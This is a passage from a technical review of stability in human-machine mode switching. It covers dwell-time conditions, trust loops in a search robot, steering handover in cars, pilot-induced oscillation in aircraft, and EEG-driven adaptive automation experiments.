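| 8 s | −33% |
| 10 s | −14% |

A team that tested this robot only at 4 s would conclude that switching was safe. If the team then slowed the switching to 6 s as a precaution, it would make the robot unstable.

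### Common and multiple Lyapunov functions

A Lyapunov function is an energy-like quantity whose decrease proves that a system settles at a resting point. It must be zero at that point and positive everywhere else, and it must keep decreasing until the system gets there, even while the system is temporarily moving away. For a ball rolling in a bowl with friction, the ball's total energy is a Lyapunov function. The method is popular because it doesn't require solving the equations of motion.

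A common Lyapunov function is a single function that decreases over time in every mode. If one exists, the system settles whatever the order and timing of the switches. For example, if operator trust had the same target in both modes, the squared distance between trust and that target would be a common Lyapunov function. The two spirals have no common Lyapunov function, because switching every 2 s makes the error grow.

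The alternative is to use a separate function for each mode. For the spirals, these work:

autonomous mode: V = x²/2 + y²

manual mode: V = x² + y²/2

Each function falls at a rate of 0.1 per second in its own mode, so after t seconds it has shrunk to e^(−0.1t) of its starting value. A switch changes the formula for V but leaves the point where it is. When x is 1 and y is 0, the autonomous function is 0.5 and the manual one is 1, so V doubles when the operator takes over. At other points V rises by less or falls, and the largest possible increase is a doubling for switches in either direction.

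A stability proof can use several Lyapunov functions if the system enters a mode only when that mode's function is lower than it was at the previous entry, as Kaustubh (2014) explains in *The design and analysis of steering interactions between automated vehicle and human*. Under this rule, a search robot would sometimes have to refuse to let its operator steer, so limiting the average rate of switching is more practical.

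### The average dwell time condition

João Hespanha and Stephen Morse published the standard result in 1999. Suppose V falls at a rate λ within each mode and grows by at most a factor μ at each switch. After t seconds and N switches,

V(t) ≤ μ^N × e^(−λt) × V(0)

The decay has to outpace the growth. An average dwell time of τ means that the number of switches in any period of length t is limited:

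N ≤ N₀ + t/τ

The constant N₀ permits short bursts. Substituting the limit for N gives

V(t) ≤ μ^N₀ × e^(−(λ − ln(μ)/τ)t) × V(0)

The right-hand side shrinks toward zero if λ is greater than ln(μ)/τ, which is the same as

τ > ln(μ) / λ

In the spiral example, μ is 2 and λ is 0.1 per second, so the condition guarantees stability when the average dwell time exceeds ln(2)/0.1, or about 6.9 s. That agrees with the table, in which 6 s was still too short. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since switching exactly every 4 s is also safe.

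With an average dwell time of 10 s, the bound on V falls at 0.031 per second. If N₀ is 3, a burst of switches could first raise the bound to eight times its starting value, and the bound would then take 68 s to return to that value. The proof guarantees that the error eventually dies out, but a robot in a narrow corridor could hit a wall before then.

Versions of the theorem define λ differently. *Visual Tracking with Intermittent Visibility* (Li, Yang and Mitra, 2024) uses 2λ for the decay rate of V, so its condition is τ > ln(μ)/(2λ). Using λ from one version in the other's formula would make the required time wrong by a factor of two.

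A fixed minimum dwell time of 7 s would satisfy the condition for the spirals. A hysteresis band can also satisfy it, because trust takes time to cross the band. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (Eslami and Yu, 2026) proves that the time between switches is at least the width of the band divided by the maximum rate of change of the score that triggers them. In the cycling example, trust changes by at most 0.005 per second between 0.50 and 0.60, so the minimum is 20 s. The actual time between switches is 24 s.

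This guarantee fails if the score can jump, as a trust estimate can after a noisy reading or an intervention. A designer who needs the proof to apply to the robot's steering should therefore use a timer as well as a band. The operator's overrides are an exception, and the designer has to count them separately.

### When each mode has its own trust target

The proof requires a factor μ that limits how much V can grow at a switch. No such factor exists when the two modes have different trust targets. Suppose V is the squared distance between trust and its current target, and trust has settled at its autonomous-mode target of 0.30, so V is zero. When the operator takes over, the target jumps to 0.80 and V becomes 0.25, which is not a multiple of zero.

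Li and colleagues faced a similar difficulty with a drone that uses a camera to follow a moving target. When the target leaves the picture, the drone backs away until it can see the target again, which increases the distance between them. Li and colleagues therefore allow V to grow by a fixed amount as well as by a factor. If the drone spends long enough tracking between losses, its error converges to a limited range around zero, though not necessarily to zero. The system does not involve human trust.

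Veer and Poulakakis (2018), in *Ultimate Boundedness for Switched Systems with Multiple Equilibria Under Disturbances*, treat the general case in which each mode has its own resting point. One of their motivating examples is a legged robot that switches between gaits. They assume that each mode would settle by itself and that a limited disturbance would push it only a limited distance from its resting point. If switching is slow enough on average, the system eventually stays in a bounded region that contains all the resting points. Larger disturbances make the region larger, but it doesn't shrink to a point when they disappear. Even without disturbances, the system may start in the region, leave it and return before staying for good. If all the modes share a resting point, the usual result holds, and without disturbances the system settles at that point. They don't consider trust either.

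Knowing that motion is bounded is useful for a walking robot, which might otherwise fall over, but it adds little for trust. In the cycling example, trust covers a third of the distance to its target during each 24 s turn, and the target then moves by 0.50. A proof that uses only these two facts can't rule out a distance of 1.50 just after a switch, because two-thirds of 1.50 plus 0.50 is 1.50 again. Trust only ranges from 0 to 1, so this limit is useless. A tighter limit follows more simply from the fact that trust is always moving toward either 0.30 or 0.80. Once it is between those values, it stays there however often the mode changes.

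Slower switching gives the system more time to settle when the modes share a resting point, but when they have different trust targets, it gives trust more time to move toward each one. With targets of 0.30 and 0.80, trust stays between 0.50 and 0.60 if each mode lasts 24 s, swings between 0.36 and 0.74 at 2 minutes, and covers almost the whole range from 0.30 to 0.80 at 5 minutes. A longer dwell time can therefore steady the robot's motion while making trust less steady.

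### Motion, trust and mode can settle separately

Whether the robot's motion settles, whether trust settles, and whether the system stops changing modes are separate questions that are easy to confuse. The earlier examples have different combinations of answers. The motion column assumes that the robot steers as in the spiral example.

| Case | Robot's motion | Operator trust | Mode |
|---|---|---|---|
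| Cycling with the 0.50–0.60 band | settles, because turns last 24 s | swings between 0.50 and 0.60 | keeps alternating |
| Chatter at a single threshold | may settle or grow, depending on the timing | stays close to 0.55 | keeps alternating |
| Lock-in with trust below the threshold | settles | settles at 0.30 | stays manual |

Lock-in is stable in every column, even though it leaves a capable robot unused. A stability proof would only confirm that the robot will stay unused, so designers have to ask which trust level and mode the system settles into, as well as whether it settles.

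The average dwell time condition also takes the rate of switching as given. In a trust loop, trust determines when the mode changes, so a separate proof is needed that the changes are infrequent enough. If the loop cycles, it makes more sense to ask whether trust returns to the same cycle after a disturbance than whether it settles at a resting point. In the two-threshold example, trust returns to the cycle at the first switch after the disturbance, because it is then exactly at 0.50 or 0.60.

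### Handing over the steering of a car

Kaustubh's thesis, written at Delft University of Technology, applies the dwell time condition to a car whose steering switches between a driver and software. The driver is a mathematical model that looks about 15 m ahead and turns the wheel through simulated arm muscles, while the software looks about 50 m ahead. The thesis doesn't model trust. The driver model doesn't adapt to how well the software steers, and a timer determines when control switches.

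To compare the two modes, Kaustubh had to describe them with the same 12 variables. Each mode had been stable in its original form, but the enlarged versions failed the stability test because the idle controller's variables did not decay. Kaustubh fixed this by making them decay very fast. This conveniently assumes that a driver who gives up the wheel returns almost at once to a neutral state, whereas a real driver might keep a tense grip for several seconds.

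A numerical test then showed that the two modes had no common quadratic Lyapunov function. Kaustubh calculated a separate function for each mode and took the worst-case ratio between them as μ. The resulting average dwell time was 5.13 s.

Kaustubh chose an average instead of a fixed minimum so that a driver who panicked could take the wheel back early. The thesis sets the time in automated mode at 1.5 s, based on the shortest human reaction time. For the average to reach 5.13 s, the driver must then steer for at least

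2 × 5.13 − 1.5 = 8.76 s

If the modes alternated at exactly these times, the software would steer for only about 15% of the journey. But the arrangement suits an operator's override, because the operator can take over quickly and the software then has to wait.

Kaustubh simulated a 3 m lane change at 100 km/h with two switching schedules. When control changed hands every second, the driver model steered aggressively and the steering torques oscillated. When the software steered for 5 s, the driver for 15 s and the software for another 10 s, the driver's torque died down after each bend. A system can break a sufficient condition for stability without being unstable. The software's torque stayed within limits even with switching every second, so the simulation shows uncomfortable driving more clearly than instability.

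Meeting the stability condition does not make a lane change safe. *The modeling of transfer of steering between automated vehicle and human driver* (Kaustubh, Willemsen and Mazo Espinosa, 2016) separately checks that the car stays within 0.3 m of its intended path and doesn't turn too sharply. In one set of checks, the driver's steering gain, which is how strongly the driver responds to an error, had to stay between 0.98 and 1.02. Few real drivers are likely to keep it within 2%. The paper describes its results as initial and based on simulation.

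### How delay uses up the margin

Eslami and Yu analyse "agentic" systems, in which an AI agent can change how a machine is controlled while the machine is running. The agent might adjust the controller's settings, switch to another controller or call an outside planning tool. Their analysis allows human instructions as an input but does not include human trust.

The danger that the spirals illustrate also appears in Eslami and Yu's simulated example, which has two modes, each stable alone. Their published equations imply that if the system alternated between the modes extremely fast, with equal time in each, the error would double about every 0.6 s. They point out that a rule can cause such instability even if it always selects the mode that looks best at that moment. The search robot's allocation rule works in much the same way.

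Delay slows the decay within each mode, so the system needs longer between switches:

τ > ln(μ) / (λ − β × delay)

The constant β is the cost of delay. In the example, μ is 2.2, λ is 0.609 per second and β is 2.5, which gives these average dwell times:

| Total delay | Required average dwell time |
|---|---|
| none | 1.30 s |
| 0.05 s | 1.6 s |
| 0.10 s | 2.2 s |
| 0.20 s | 7.2 s |
| 0.25 s | no guarantee |

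The required time rises slowly at first and then steeply, because the delay uses up most of the decay. Changes to the controller's settings also reduce the margin. In one simulation, slow adjustments, a delay of 0.03 s and an average dwell time of 4 s gave a margin of 0.217, and the error died out. In another, fast adjustments, a delay of 0.20 s and a dwell time of 0.4 s gave a margin of −4.66, and the error grew. The two cases are too far apart to show whether the formula places the stability boundary correctly.

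A wider set of simulations should have tested that, but its result is unclear. Eslami and Yu give the boundary without delay as about 1.2 s in one place and 1.35 s in another. Since the condition is sufficient, the system must settle above 1.30 s and may also settle below it, which is compatible with a boundary of 1.2 s but not 1.35 s. The constants may be wrong, because the decay rate of 0.609 leaves out a delayed term in the simulated equations. With that term included and the delay set to zero, one mode decays at only about 0.10 per second. The 1.30 s figure is therefore better as an illustration of the method than as a guarantee for the simulated system.

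The table is also consistent with the search robot steering stably despite its 15 s delay in estimating trust. Eslami and Yu's total delay includes delays in deciding to switch, as well as delays in sensing and control. But an old trust estimate affects only when the mode changes, and the dwell time condition holds whatever the timing of the switches, provided they are infrequent enough on average. A delay between the camera and the wheels, by contrast, affects the steering the whole time.

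### Trust in a robot that shares a load

*Trust-Based Variable Impedance Control and Passivity-Based Switched System Analysis* (Liao, 2023), a Clemson University dissertation, comes closer to a trust loop. A person and a robot carry an object together while software estimates the person's trust with a dynamic Bayesian network and infers the person's intentions from the force they apply. The software uses both to adjust the robot's impedance, which is how strongly the robot resists being pushed. In a study of this task, Liao reports better efficiency, agreement and safety than with other control methods.

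Trust is therefore an estimated input to the impedance controller. The switched-system proof deals with secondary tasks, such as keeping the robot's elbow away from an obstacle, which a robot with spare joints can do without moving the object in its hand. Starting or stopping such a task can suddenly change the robot's state and break passivity, the energy property that also matters in haptic steering. The modes in the proof differ in which secondary tasks are active, not in whether the person or the robot is in charge. Liao's abstract doesn't name trust as a state in the proof or as the trigger for switching.

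The proof uses multiple Lyapunov functions and a refinement called transition-dependent average dwell time, which sets separate limits for different kinds of switch. For example, if λ is 0.1 per second, V can quadruple when a task starts, and V doesn't grow when the task stops, a single limit based on the worse switch would require an average of ln(4)/0.1, or 13.9 s, in each mode, or 27.7 s for a full cycle. But V can quadruple only once per cycle, so an average of 13.9 s for the full cycle is enough.

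Under these conditions, Liao proves a weak form of passivity and a "practical" form of stability, meaning the system will get close to its resting point but may not reach it. If handing control to the operator disturbs the search robot's motion less than resuming does, separate limits could allow a quick handover but require a longer wait before the robot resumes steering.

### A proof in which trust is a state

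The proof for the event-triggered framework by Williams and colleagues covers trust, which the model treats as a changing quantity along with the commander's estimate of performance and the robots' positions. Trust moves toward the estimated performance, by a rule like the one in the search robot's loop, and determines how large a formation the commander asks for.

The commander and the robots exchange status reports and commands only when the old information has become inaccurate enough and a minimum time has passed. The commander can attend to other work between these events. The events update information but don't switch between autonomous and manual mode, so the theorem isn't a dwell time result for handovers.

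The proof depends on seven assumptions. The first six are technical conditions on the parts of the model, such as continuity and convexity. One of them requires the commander's response to vary smoothly with trust, which excludes a rule that changes modes abruptly at a trust level of 0.55. The seventh, which is the most demanding, requires the robots' side and the commander's side each to have a Lyapunov function that falls whenever it is large compared with the other side's. It also requires that any influence be weaker after a full trip around the loop than when it started, and that new information never raise either function.

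Williams and colleagues require the influence that returns around the loop to stay below a limit, which is known as a small-gain condition. It is a more general version of the limit in the blended-control example, where a loop gain below 1 ruled out both lock-in and lasting oscillation.

If all the assumptions hold and the minimum times between events are short enough, the whole system approaches one shared resting set from any starting point. Trust then ends at the same level whether the commander's trust started low or high. A loop that can settle at either of two trust levels, or that keeps cycling, can't satisfy all the assumptions.

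The proof also has to rule out infinitely many events in a finite time, which control theorists call Zeno behaviour. For example, each bounce of an ideal ball is shorter than the last, and infinitely many fit into a few seconds. The framework prevents this with two timers, which set a minimum time between status reports and a minimum time between commands. Any three consecutive events include two of the same type, so the first and third are at least T apart, where T is the shorter minimum time. At most 2t/T + 1 events can therefore occur in t seconds. With both timers at 1 s, the limit is 61 events in 30 seconds.

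Williams and colleagues simulated missions in which trust started at 0.01, 0.50 or 0.99. Trust reached the same level from all three starting points when the minimum gap was 0.1 s or 1 s, but not when it was 20 s. This is the opposite of the dwell time result, where longer gaps are safer, because here a long gap leaves the commander acting on old information.

The robots' motion was less steady than trust. Their formation followed a constantly moving reference path and kept oscillating around it. A controller ten times as strong reduced the oscillation tenfold but didn't remove it.

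The simulated commander's trust also changes far faster than most people's seems to. Its time constant is 2 s, whereas the data from 51 participants that Williams and colleagues later analysed imply a time constant of minutes for most people. A 20 s gap might do less harm if trust changed more slowly, but the simulation doesn't test that.

Checking the seventh assumption requires finding suitable functions, which Williams and colleagues say is challenging for all but the simplest systems. They suggest using the intuition behind the conditions to choose settings instead. For the search robot, the designer would lack information about the operator more than about the machine. The designer would need to know how much trust changes when the robot's share of the steering changes, and that depends on the trust target during manual driving, which is hard to measure.

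## Pilot-induced oscillation in aircraft

A pilot trying to hold an aircraft steady can make it swing up and down. The pilot corrects an error, but the aircraft responds late and passes the intended attitude, and the next correction adds to the motion. Engineers call this pilot-induced oscillation (PIO) and have measured its effects in flight. It depends on delay and gain, which also made the search robot's trust loop oscillate.

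The National Research Council's *Aviation Safety and Pilot Control* (1997) presents the findings of a committee that studied pilot-induced oscillation (PIO) at NASA's request. The committee traces PIO back to the time of the Wright brothers. Most pilots have experienced a mild form while getting used to a new aircraft, and it disappears with practice. Severe events are rare, but some have destroyed aircraft. The oscillations in severe events almost always have a frequency between 0.2 and 3 Hz.

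### When a correction adds to the motion

Suppose the nose is higher than the pilot wants. The pilot pushes the stick forward and the nose starts to drop. The pilot eases off as the nose nears the right attitude, but the aircraft is still responding to the earlier push, so the nose drops too far. The pilot then pulls back, and the nose rises too far for the same reason.

In a simple model, the stick sets how fast the nose moves, and the pilot moves the stick in proportion to the error:

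rate of change of error = −K × error as it was τ seconds ago

The gain K is how strongly the pilot and aircraft together respond to an error. The delay τ includes the pilot's reaction time and the lags in the controls. Substituting sin(ωt), as in the blended-control example, gives ω × τ = π/2 and K = ω at the boundary between swings that die out and swings that grow. The limit is therefore

K × τ = π/2, or about 1.57

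Swings die out below this value and grow above it. At this value, each cycle lasts four times the delay, so a delay of 0.30 s produces a cycle of 1.2 s.

Engineers usually describe the same effect as phase lag, the fraction of a cycle by which the response trails the command. The nose's angle already trails the stick by 90°, a quarter of a cycle, because the stick controls how fast the nose rotates and the angle takes time to build up. If delay adds another 90°, the response is half a cycle late, and a correction meant to oppose the motion reinforces it. The gain then determines whether the swings grow.

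For example, a pilot with a gain of 3.8 per second moves the nose at 3.8° per second for each degree of error. With a delay of 0.30 s, the gain times the delay (K × τ) is 1.14, and the aircraft settles. Another 0.12 s of delay raises the product to 1.60, and the swings grow even though the pilot is flying as before. Raising the gain by half while keeping the delay at 0.30 s has a similar effect.

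### Three classes of oscillation

In *Pilot-Induced Oscillations and Human Dynamic Behavior*, McRuer (1995) proposed a classification based on theories of pilot behaviour. The National Research Council sorts oscillations into three categories by whether the aircraft and pilot keep responding in the same way throughout the event.

In Category I, the response is essentially linear, so twice the stick movement produces roughly twice the response. Neither the aircraft's nor the pilot's characteristics change during the event. The Have PIO flight experiments provide examples. This table gives the aircraft's own lag, without the pilot's reaction time. Lag depends on how fast the aircraft is swinging, so each figure applies at a frequency that engineers calculated for that configuration.

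| Configuration | Lag of pitch behind stick | Frequency of oscillation |
|---|---|---|
| 2-1 (baseline) | 161° | none |
| 2-5 | 212° | 0.43 Hz |
| 2-8 | 202° | 0.60 Hz |
| 3-1 (baseline) | 128° | none |
| 3-12 | 226° | 0.35 Hz |
| 3-13 | 224° | 0.51 Hz |
| 5-1 (baseline) | 168° | none |
| 5-9 | 217° | 0.56 Hz |
| 5-10 | 230° | 0.43 Hz |

All six configurations with a lag above 180° oscillated, and the three below 180° didn't. The National Research Council also compares two configurations that were almost identical except for their lag at high frequencies. This lag, measured as "phase delay", was 0.054 s in one and 0.19 s in the other. On a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst), pilots rated the configuration with the shorter delay 2, 2 and 3, and the other 8, 10 and 8.

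In a Category II oscillation, a control surface reaches the limit of how fast or how far it can move. This happened to a Boeing 777 during a test landing on 24 July 1994. After touchdown, the speedbrakes deployed automatically and the nose dropped. The pilot pulled back, the nose rose too far, and the pilot pushed forward. The cycle repeated twice more at 0.40 Hz, until the other pilot intervened and the nose wheel touched the runway. The elevators, which control pitch, were moving at their limit of 40 to 45° per second. The nose reached each peak about 1.4 s after the elevators did, more than half of the 2.5 s cycle.

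A limit on the elevators' speed adds delay only when the pilot makes large movements. Suppose the elevators can move at up to 40° per second, and the pilot commands them to swing back and forth at 0.40 Hz. A swing of 15° each way requires at most 38° per second, so the elevators can follow it. A swing of 30° each way requires up to 75° per second. The elevators then move constantly at their limit, reach only 25°, and peak about 0.23 s late. The aircraft may therefore handle well until the pilot makes slightly larger movements. The National Research Council estimates that 10 to 20% more stick movement can be enough to start an oscillation, with the same effect as suddenly adding 0.12 s of delay.

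Later tests showed that the 777 was also prone to a milder, linear (Category I) oscillation when pilots tried to hold an exact pitch attitude while rolling along the runway. The disturbance from the speedbrakes had turned this weakness into a Category II event.

Category III covers more complex changes in the aircraft's response or the pilot's behaviour, including changes of software mode. On 25 April 1992, the pilot of a YF-22, a prototype fighter, raised the landing gear while climbing away from a low pass over a runway. This switched the software to a setting that made the nose respond much more strongly to the stick. The designers had not intended that setting for slow flight near the ground. Test procedures also required the pilot to turn off thrust vectoring there, but it was still on. The aircraft oscillated at 0.67 Hz about 40 feet above the runway and hit the ground after four or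 five swings. The pilot escaped safely.

The change in sensitivity was dangerous because a pilot doing precise work already uses a high gain. According to the National Research Council, a further 50% increase from either the pilot or the software is typically enough to make the aircraft oscillate.

### What starts an oscillation and keeps it going

A susceptible aircraft can fly normally until something disturbs it or makes the pilot respond more strongly. The trigger may be a gust, a near collision, a fault, a change of software mode or, in one event, a loose seat under the pilot.

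A more demanding task can also trigger oscillation. US Navy test pilots flew an F-14 with a backup control system that reduced the top speed of its tail surfaces from 35 to 10° per second. They approached a refuelling tanker in small steps, and the aircraft handled well until about 5 feet from the basket at the end of the fuel hose. When it made contact, the aircraft oscillated so violently that it ended up above the tanker's tail, banked at 90°. Measurements from a similar event on a later flight showed that the pilot's stick movements had tripled in the last few seconds. The pilot had switched from holding a position beside the tanker, to within feet, to aiming for the basket, which required accuracy to within inches.

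A sudden takeover from an autopilot can also trigger pilot-induced oscillation, because pilots may keep responding as though the aircraft still behaved as they remember. The National Research Council gives the example of an ATR 72 that crashed in Indiana in 1994. Ice had probably weakened the pilots' roll control, but the autopilot hid the problem until it disconnected, and the pilots never regained stable flight.

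During an oscillation, the pilot's behaviour can change and sustain it. At first, the pilot reacts to each error after a short delay (compensatory control). Once the swings become regular, the pilot can anticipate them and move the stick in step with the aircraft (synchronous control). This removes the pilot's reaction delay but not the aircraft's. Typical oscillations run at 0.3 to 0.8 Hz under compensatory control and 0.6 to 1.5 Hz under synchronous control. Pilots in severe events often feel disconnected from the aircraft even though their own movements keep the oscillation going.

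During a T-38 trainer flight in 1960, an automatic stabilising system started a small oscillation, so the pilot switched the system off and took control. Within about one cycle, a new oscillation at 1.2 Hz was subjecting the aircraft to 5 g in each direction. It grew to 8 g, close to the aircraft's design limit, and stopped when the pilot let go of the controls. The National Research Council considers the pilot's behaviour almost certainly synchronous. Letting go usually works because most aircraft are stable without the pilot's corrections, but it is much riskier at a height of 40 feet.

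### How engineers predict and prevent it

Designers start by limiting lag. Under one widely used criterion, a phase delay above 0.15 s is a warning sign during approach and landing, as is one above 0.19 s during rapid manoeuvres or precise tracking. In an aircraft like the one in the simple model, phase delay is half the aircraft's own delay, so these limits allow aircraft delays of 0.30 s and 0.38 s, not counting the pilot's reaction time.

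The Smith-Geddes criterion uses the 180° limit that cleanly separated the Have PIO configurations, but in a wider review of 51 cases it flagged 48 as susceptible, although only 17 had oscillated. It also failed to flag the T-38, whose calculated lag was well below 180°, because it assumes a linear response. According to the National Research Council, in 1997 engineers had no validated criteria for Categories II and III, and the US Federal Aviation Administration had no structured criteria for certifying aircraft against these problems.

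Simulators can help reveal this problem, but the signs can be subtle. Several pilots flew the YF-22's accident profile in a simulator with no moving cockpit and could not reproduce the oscillation. The 777's simulator had the same weakness as the aircraft, but pilots experienced it as harder work and poorer accuracy. Engineers sometimes ignore clear warnings. The National Research Council describes an aircraft that oscillated on each of its first five flights and dangerously on its sixth. Simulations had revealed the problem beforehand, but the response was that "pilots wouldn't fly like that."

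Demanding tasks make hidden problems easier to find. In a demonstration for the committee, a pilot in a modified Learjet approached a runway lined up 300 feet to one side of it. At about 150 feet, the instructor asked the pilot to move across and land. This was easy with the normal controls. With slower control surfaces, the aircraft flew normally until the pilot tried to move across, and then it oscillated. On another approach with the same slow surfaces, the pilot avoided the oscillation by flying differently.

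Testing with many pilots also helps, since a problem may not appear with the first few. None of the first five 777 test pilots had difficulty landing. The manufacturer Saab developed a harsher test in which the pilot repeatedly moves the stick from one extreme to the other, timing the movements to make delays build up. This test can reveal the type of problem that crashed a JAS 39 fighter at an air display in 1993. In that accident, the delay between the stick and the aircraft's response grew from less than 0.1 s to about 0.8 s, and the pilot ejected after 5.9 s.

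Engineers can fix a problem by shortening delays, using faster control surfaces or reducing the gain. Boeing cut the gain in one part of the 777's pitch software from 8.0 to 3.0 at touchdown. The committee also advises smooth mode changes, and tentatively suggests that the aircraft's sensitivity should change by no more than about 50% during precise tasks. Some remedies involve trade-offs. Filtering the pilot's commands can prevent them from making a flexible airframe vibrate, but it adds delay, just as averaging delays a trust estimate.

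### Why the committee objected to blaming pilots

The National Research Council committee disliked the term "pilot-induced" because it presumes that the pilot is at fault. It preferred "aircraft-pilot coupling" for all such problems and "pilot-involved oscillation" for those that oscillate. The committee concluded that most severe events result from design deficiencies that mislead pilots into making the motion worse. Investigators often list pilot error as the cause because an aircraft is usually stable when nobody is correcting its path. They can often work out afterwards what the pilot should have done, but a pilot can rarely do so during the event. The committee accepted pilot error as the explanation when a pilot uses a style of control that doesn't suit the task.

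An incident in 1995 supports the committee's view. A Northwest Airlines Airbus A320 rolled about 15° to each side for 30 s while approaching Washington National Airport in gusty wind. The captain reported a roll that nobody had commanded, but the flight recorder showed large, repeated stick movements and normally working control surfaces. About ten similar incidents had already occurred on other A320s with the same flap setting. Airbus had developed software that made the aircraft less sensitive to sideways stick movements, but Northwest hadn't installed it. After airlines adopted the software and changed their procedures, they reported no further problems up to the time of the committee's report, which suggests that poor flying wasn't the main cause.

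The problem is also harder to study because airline pilots often blame these events on their own lack of skill, and the committee suspects that many therefore go unreported. A team studying a trust loop could make the same mistake by attributing frequent mode changes to an indecisive operator without checking the allocation rule.

### How far the comparison with trust goes

The comparison between these oscillations and operator trust is only an analogy, since the National Research Council doesn't make it. Its closest remark is that pilots from one culture might quickly disconnect automation they don't understand, while pilots from another might keep believing that the automation performs better than they do. This remark concerns willingness to rely on automation and doesn't describe a loop in which performance and trust affect each other.

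Delay has a similar effect on the search robot and the aircraft. Under the single-threshold rule, the robot has a 54 s cycle for a 15 s delay, a ratio of 3.6 to one, close to the simple aircraft's four to one.

Gain limits the stable delay in a trust loop much as it does in the aircraft, but only when the gain is high. In the blended-control example, trust has a time constant of 60 s, so dividing the loop gain by 60 gives the equivalent of K. At a loop gain of 10, the longest stable delay τ is about 10 s, so K × τ is about 1.7, close to the aircraft's limit of 1.57. At lower gains the two systems behave differently, because trust moves toward a target by itself, whereas the nose in the simple model stays where it is until the pilot moves it. A trust loop with a gain below 1 therefore settles whatever the delay, but the simple aircraft will oscillate at any gain if the delay is long enough.

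A robot that hands steering back to its operator in a narrow doorway creates much the same difficulty as an autopilot that disconnects unexpectedly. The operator has to take over at an awkward moment and may not know how the robot will respond. This can even cause a real pilot-induced oscillation. If the video link and the operator's reactions add up to a delay of 0.8 s, the simple model predicts that the robot's heading will start to oscillate when the gain exceeds about 2 per second, with a period of just over 3 s. An operator who then scrapes the door frame might blame the robot and trust it less. The steering record could therefore show an oscillation with a period of a few seconds while the mode record shows another with a period of about a minute, and the two would need different remedies.

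A trust loop is much harder to observe because it is slower. The YF-22 completed its four or five swings in about 7 s. The same number of 54 s trust cycles would take about four minutes, and in that time the robot might reach a different part of the building or the operator might become tired.

Engineers can also record a pilot's stick movements and the aircraft's motion directly, and calculate the lag between them to about a tenth of a second. They can't record an operator's trust directly, and have to infer it from occasional ratings and ambiguous interventions.

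Trust has no well-tested equivalent of the pilot models either. The crossover model is based on the finding that pilots adapt to different aircraft so that pilot and aircraft together behave much like the simple delayed equation. In the Have PIO tests, frequencies calculated from models of compensatory pilots closely matched the observed frequencies. There is no comparable evidence that operators adjust their trust as regularly. Even the pilot models describe fully developed oscillations much better than their onset.

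When researchers added 0.1 s of delay to a helicopter's controls while its pilot tried to stay level with a moving vehicle, the pilot's rating worsened from 5 to 7 and a clear tendency to oscillate appeared. The National Research Council warns that physical coupling between the helicopter's motion, the stick and the pilot may have mattered more than the delay. Trust researchers could easily copy this type of experiment by adding a known delay to the trust estimate. In the search robot's example, increasing the delay from 15 to 25 s should lengthen the cycle from 54 to about 85 s. If the cycle didn't change, delay in the estimate probably wouldn't be causing the oscillation.

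## Mode switching observed in experiments

Since the 1990s, researchers have built loops in which a person's state determines a machine's mode, and the mode then changes the person's state. The early loops measured engagement (how absorbed a person is in a task) rather than trust. Later experiments with mobile robots recorded mode changes made by operators, software or both. Frequent switching helped people in some of these experiments and hindered them in others.

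### Loops driven by brain waves

An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Beta waves (13–22 Hz) tend to strengthen as people become more alert, while alpha (8–13 Hz) and theta (4–8 Hz) waves tend to weaken. Pope, Bogart and Bartolome (1995), in *Biocybernetic system evaluates indices of operator engagement in automated task*, combined these bands into several candidate indices of engagement. Software used each index to switch tasks between manual and automatic mode.

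Under negative feedback, the software automated a task when engagement rose and returned it to the person when engagement fell. Under positive feedback, it did the reverse. An index unrelated to engagement should produce the same switching pattern under both rules, because the mode wouldn't affect it. An index that tracked engagement should produce short, regular periods in each mode under negative feedback and longer, more variable ones under positive feedback. In tests on six people, beta / (alpha + theta) gave the strongest contrast between the two rules.

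Pope and colleagues therefore took frequent switching as a sign that the loop was working. Like a thermostat, it kept engagement within a narrow range by repeatedly changing the mode. The cycling was deliberate, and the mode itself did not need to stay constant. The search robot's operator, who has to look up from the map and find the joystick at every handover, would probably judge the same pattern differently.

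Freeman (1995), in *Functional Relationships Among Monitoring Performance*, repeated the experiment with 36 people, 12 for each of three indices. In manual mode, participants used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on a cross. They completed three 16-minute trials, in which the rule alternated between negative and positive feedback every four minutes. The index beta / (alpha + theta) consistently produced more switches under negative than positive feedback, while beta / alpha and 1 / alpha produced no consistent pattern.

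Participants tracked the cross slightly better under negative feedback, with an average error of 11.07 compared with 12.03. Technical problems limited these figures to 18 people, and they cover only the manual turns. There is little evidence that the extra switching caused the improvement, because the choice of index clearly affected how much more the software switched under negative feedback but had no significant effect on how much better people tracked. With only six people per index, though, the experiment could easily have missed such an effect.

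The rule may have been part of the problem, because Freeman's software responded to whether the index was rising or falling, regardless of its level. Prinzel (1998) points out in *A Psychophysiological Assessment of the Efficacy of Event-Related Potentials and Electroencephalogram* that such a rule can automate the task for someone who is barely engaged, just because their engagement has risen a little.

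### The same switches at the wrong moments

Prinzel's software instead compared the index with each person's own average at rest. Every 2 s, it recalculated the index from the latest 20 s of EEG. Twelve people each did one 16-minute trial under each rule. On average, the software switched modes 69 times per trial under negative feedback (about once every 14 s) and 51 times under positive feedback (about once every 19 s).

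The difference was significant, but 51 switches is surprisingly many for a rule that should tend to keep the current mode. Most of them probably came from ordinary fluctuations in the EEG. Similar fluctuations presumably caused many of the 69 switches under negative feedback too, so the loop's own cycling may account for only a minority of those.

The experiment compared the adaptive group with two other groups of 12 participants each. In the "yoked" group, each participant received the same sequence of mode changes as one person in the adaptive group. In the other, participants received the same number of changes at random times. Switching was therefore equally frequent in all three groups, but it depended on the participant's own EEG only in the adaptive group.

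| Group | Average tracking error | Average workload rating |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 8.55 | 63.7 |
| Yoked | 11.06 | 88.0 |
| Random | 10.45 | 88.5 |

The advantage was greatest under negative feedback, where the adaptive group tracked better and reported less workload than any other combination of group and rule. Switching at the right moments clearly beat switching equally often at arbitrary moments, so the adaptation was useful. No group stayed in one mode throughout, so it is unknown whether adaptive switching also beat not switching at all. The adaptive group's advantage may have come as much from badly timed switches harming the two comparison groups as from its own well-timed switches.

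The EEG results also show how comparing averages between modes can mislead in such loops. Under negative feedback, the engagement index averaged more than 11 in automatic mode and about 8 in manual mode, mostly because the rule selected automatic mode whenever the index was high. The difference is therefore not evidence that automation made people more engaged.

Records of trust would have a similar problem. In the search robot's cycle between 0.50 and 0.60, trust averages about 0.55 in both modes, although it falls during the robot's turns and rises during the operator's. To find out whether a mode raises or lowers trust, a researcher has to look at how trust changes within each turn, not at its average.

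### Switching on a timer

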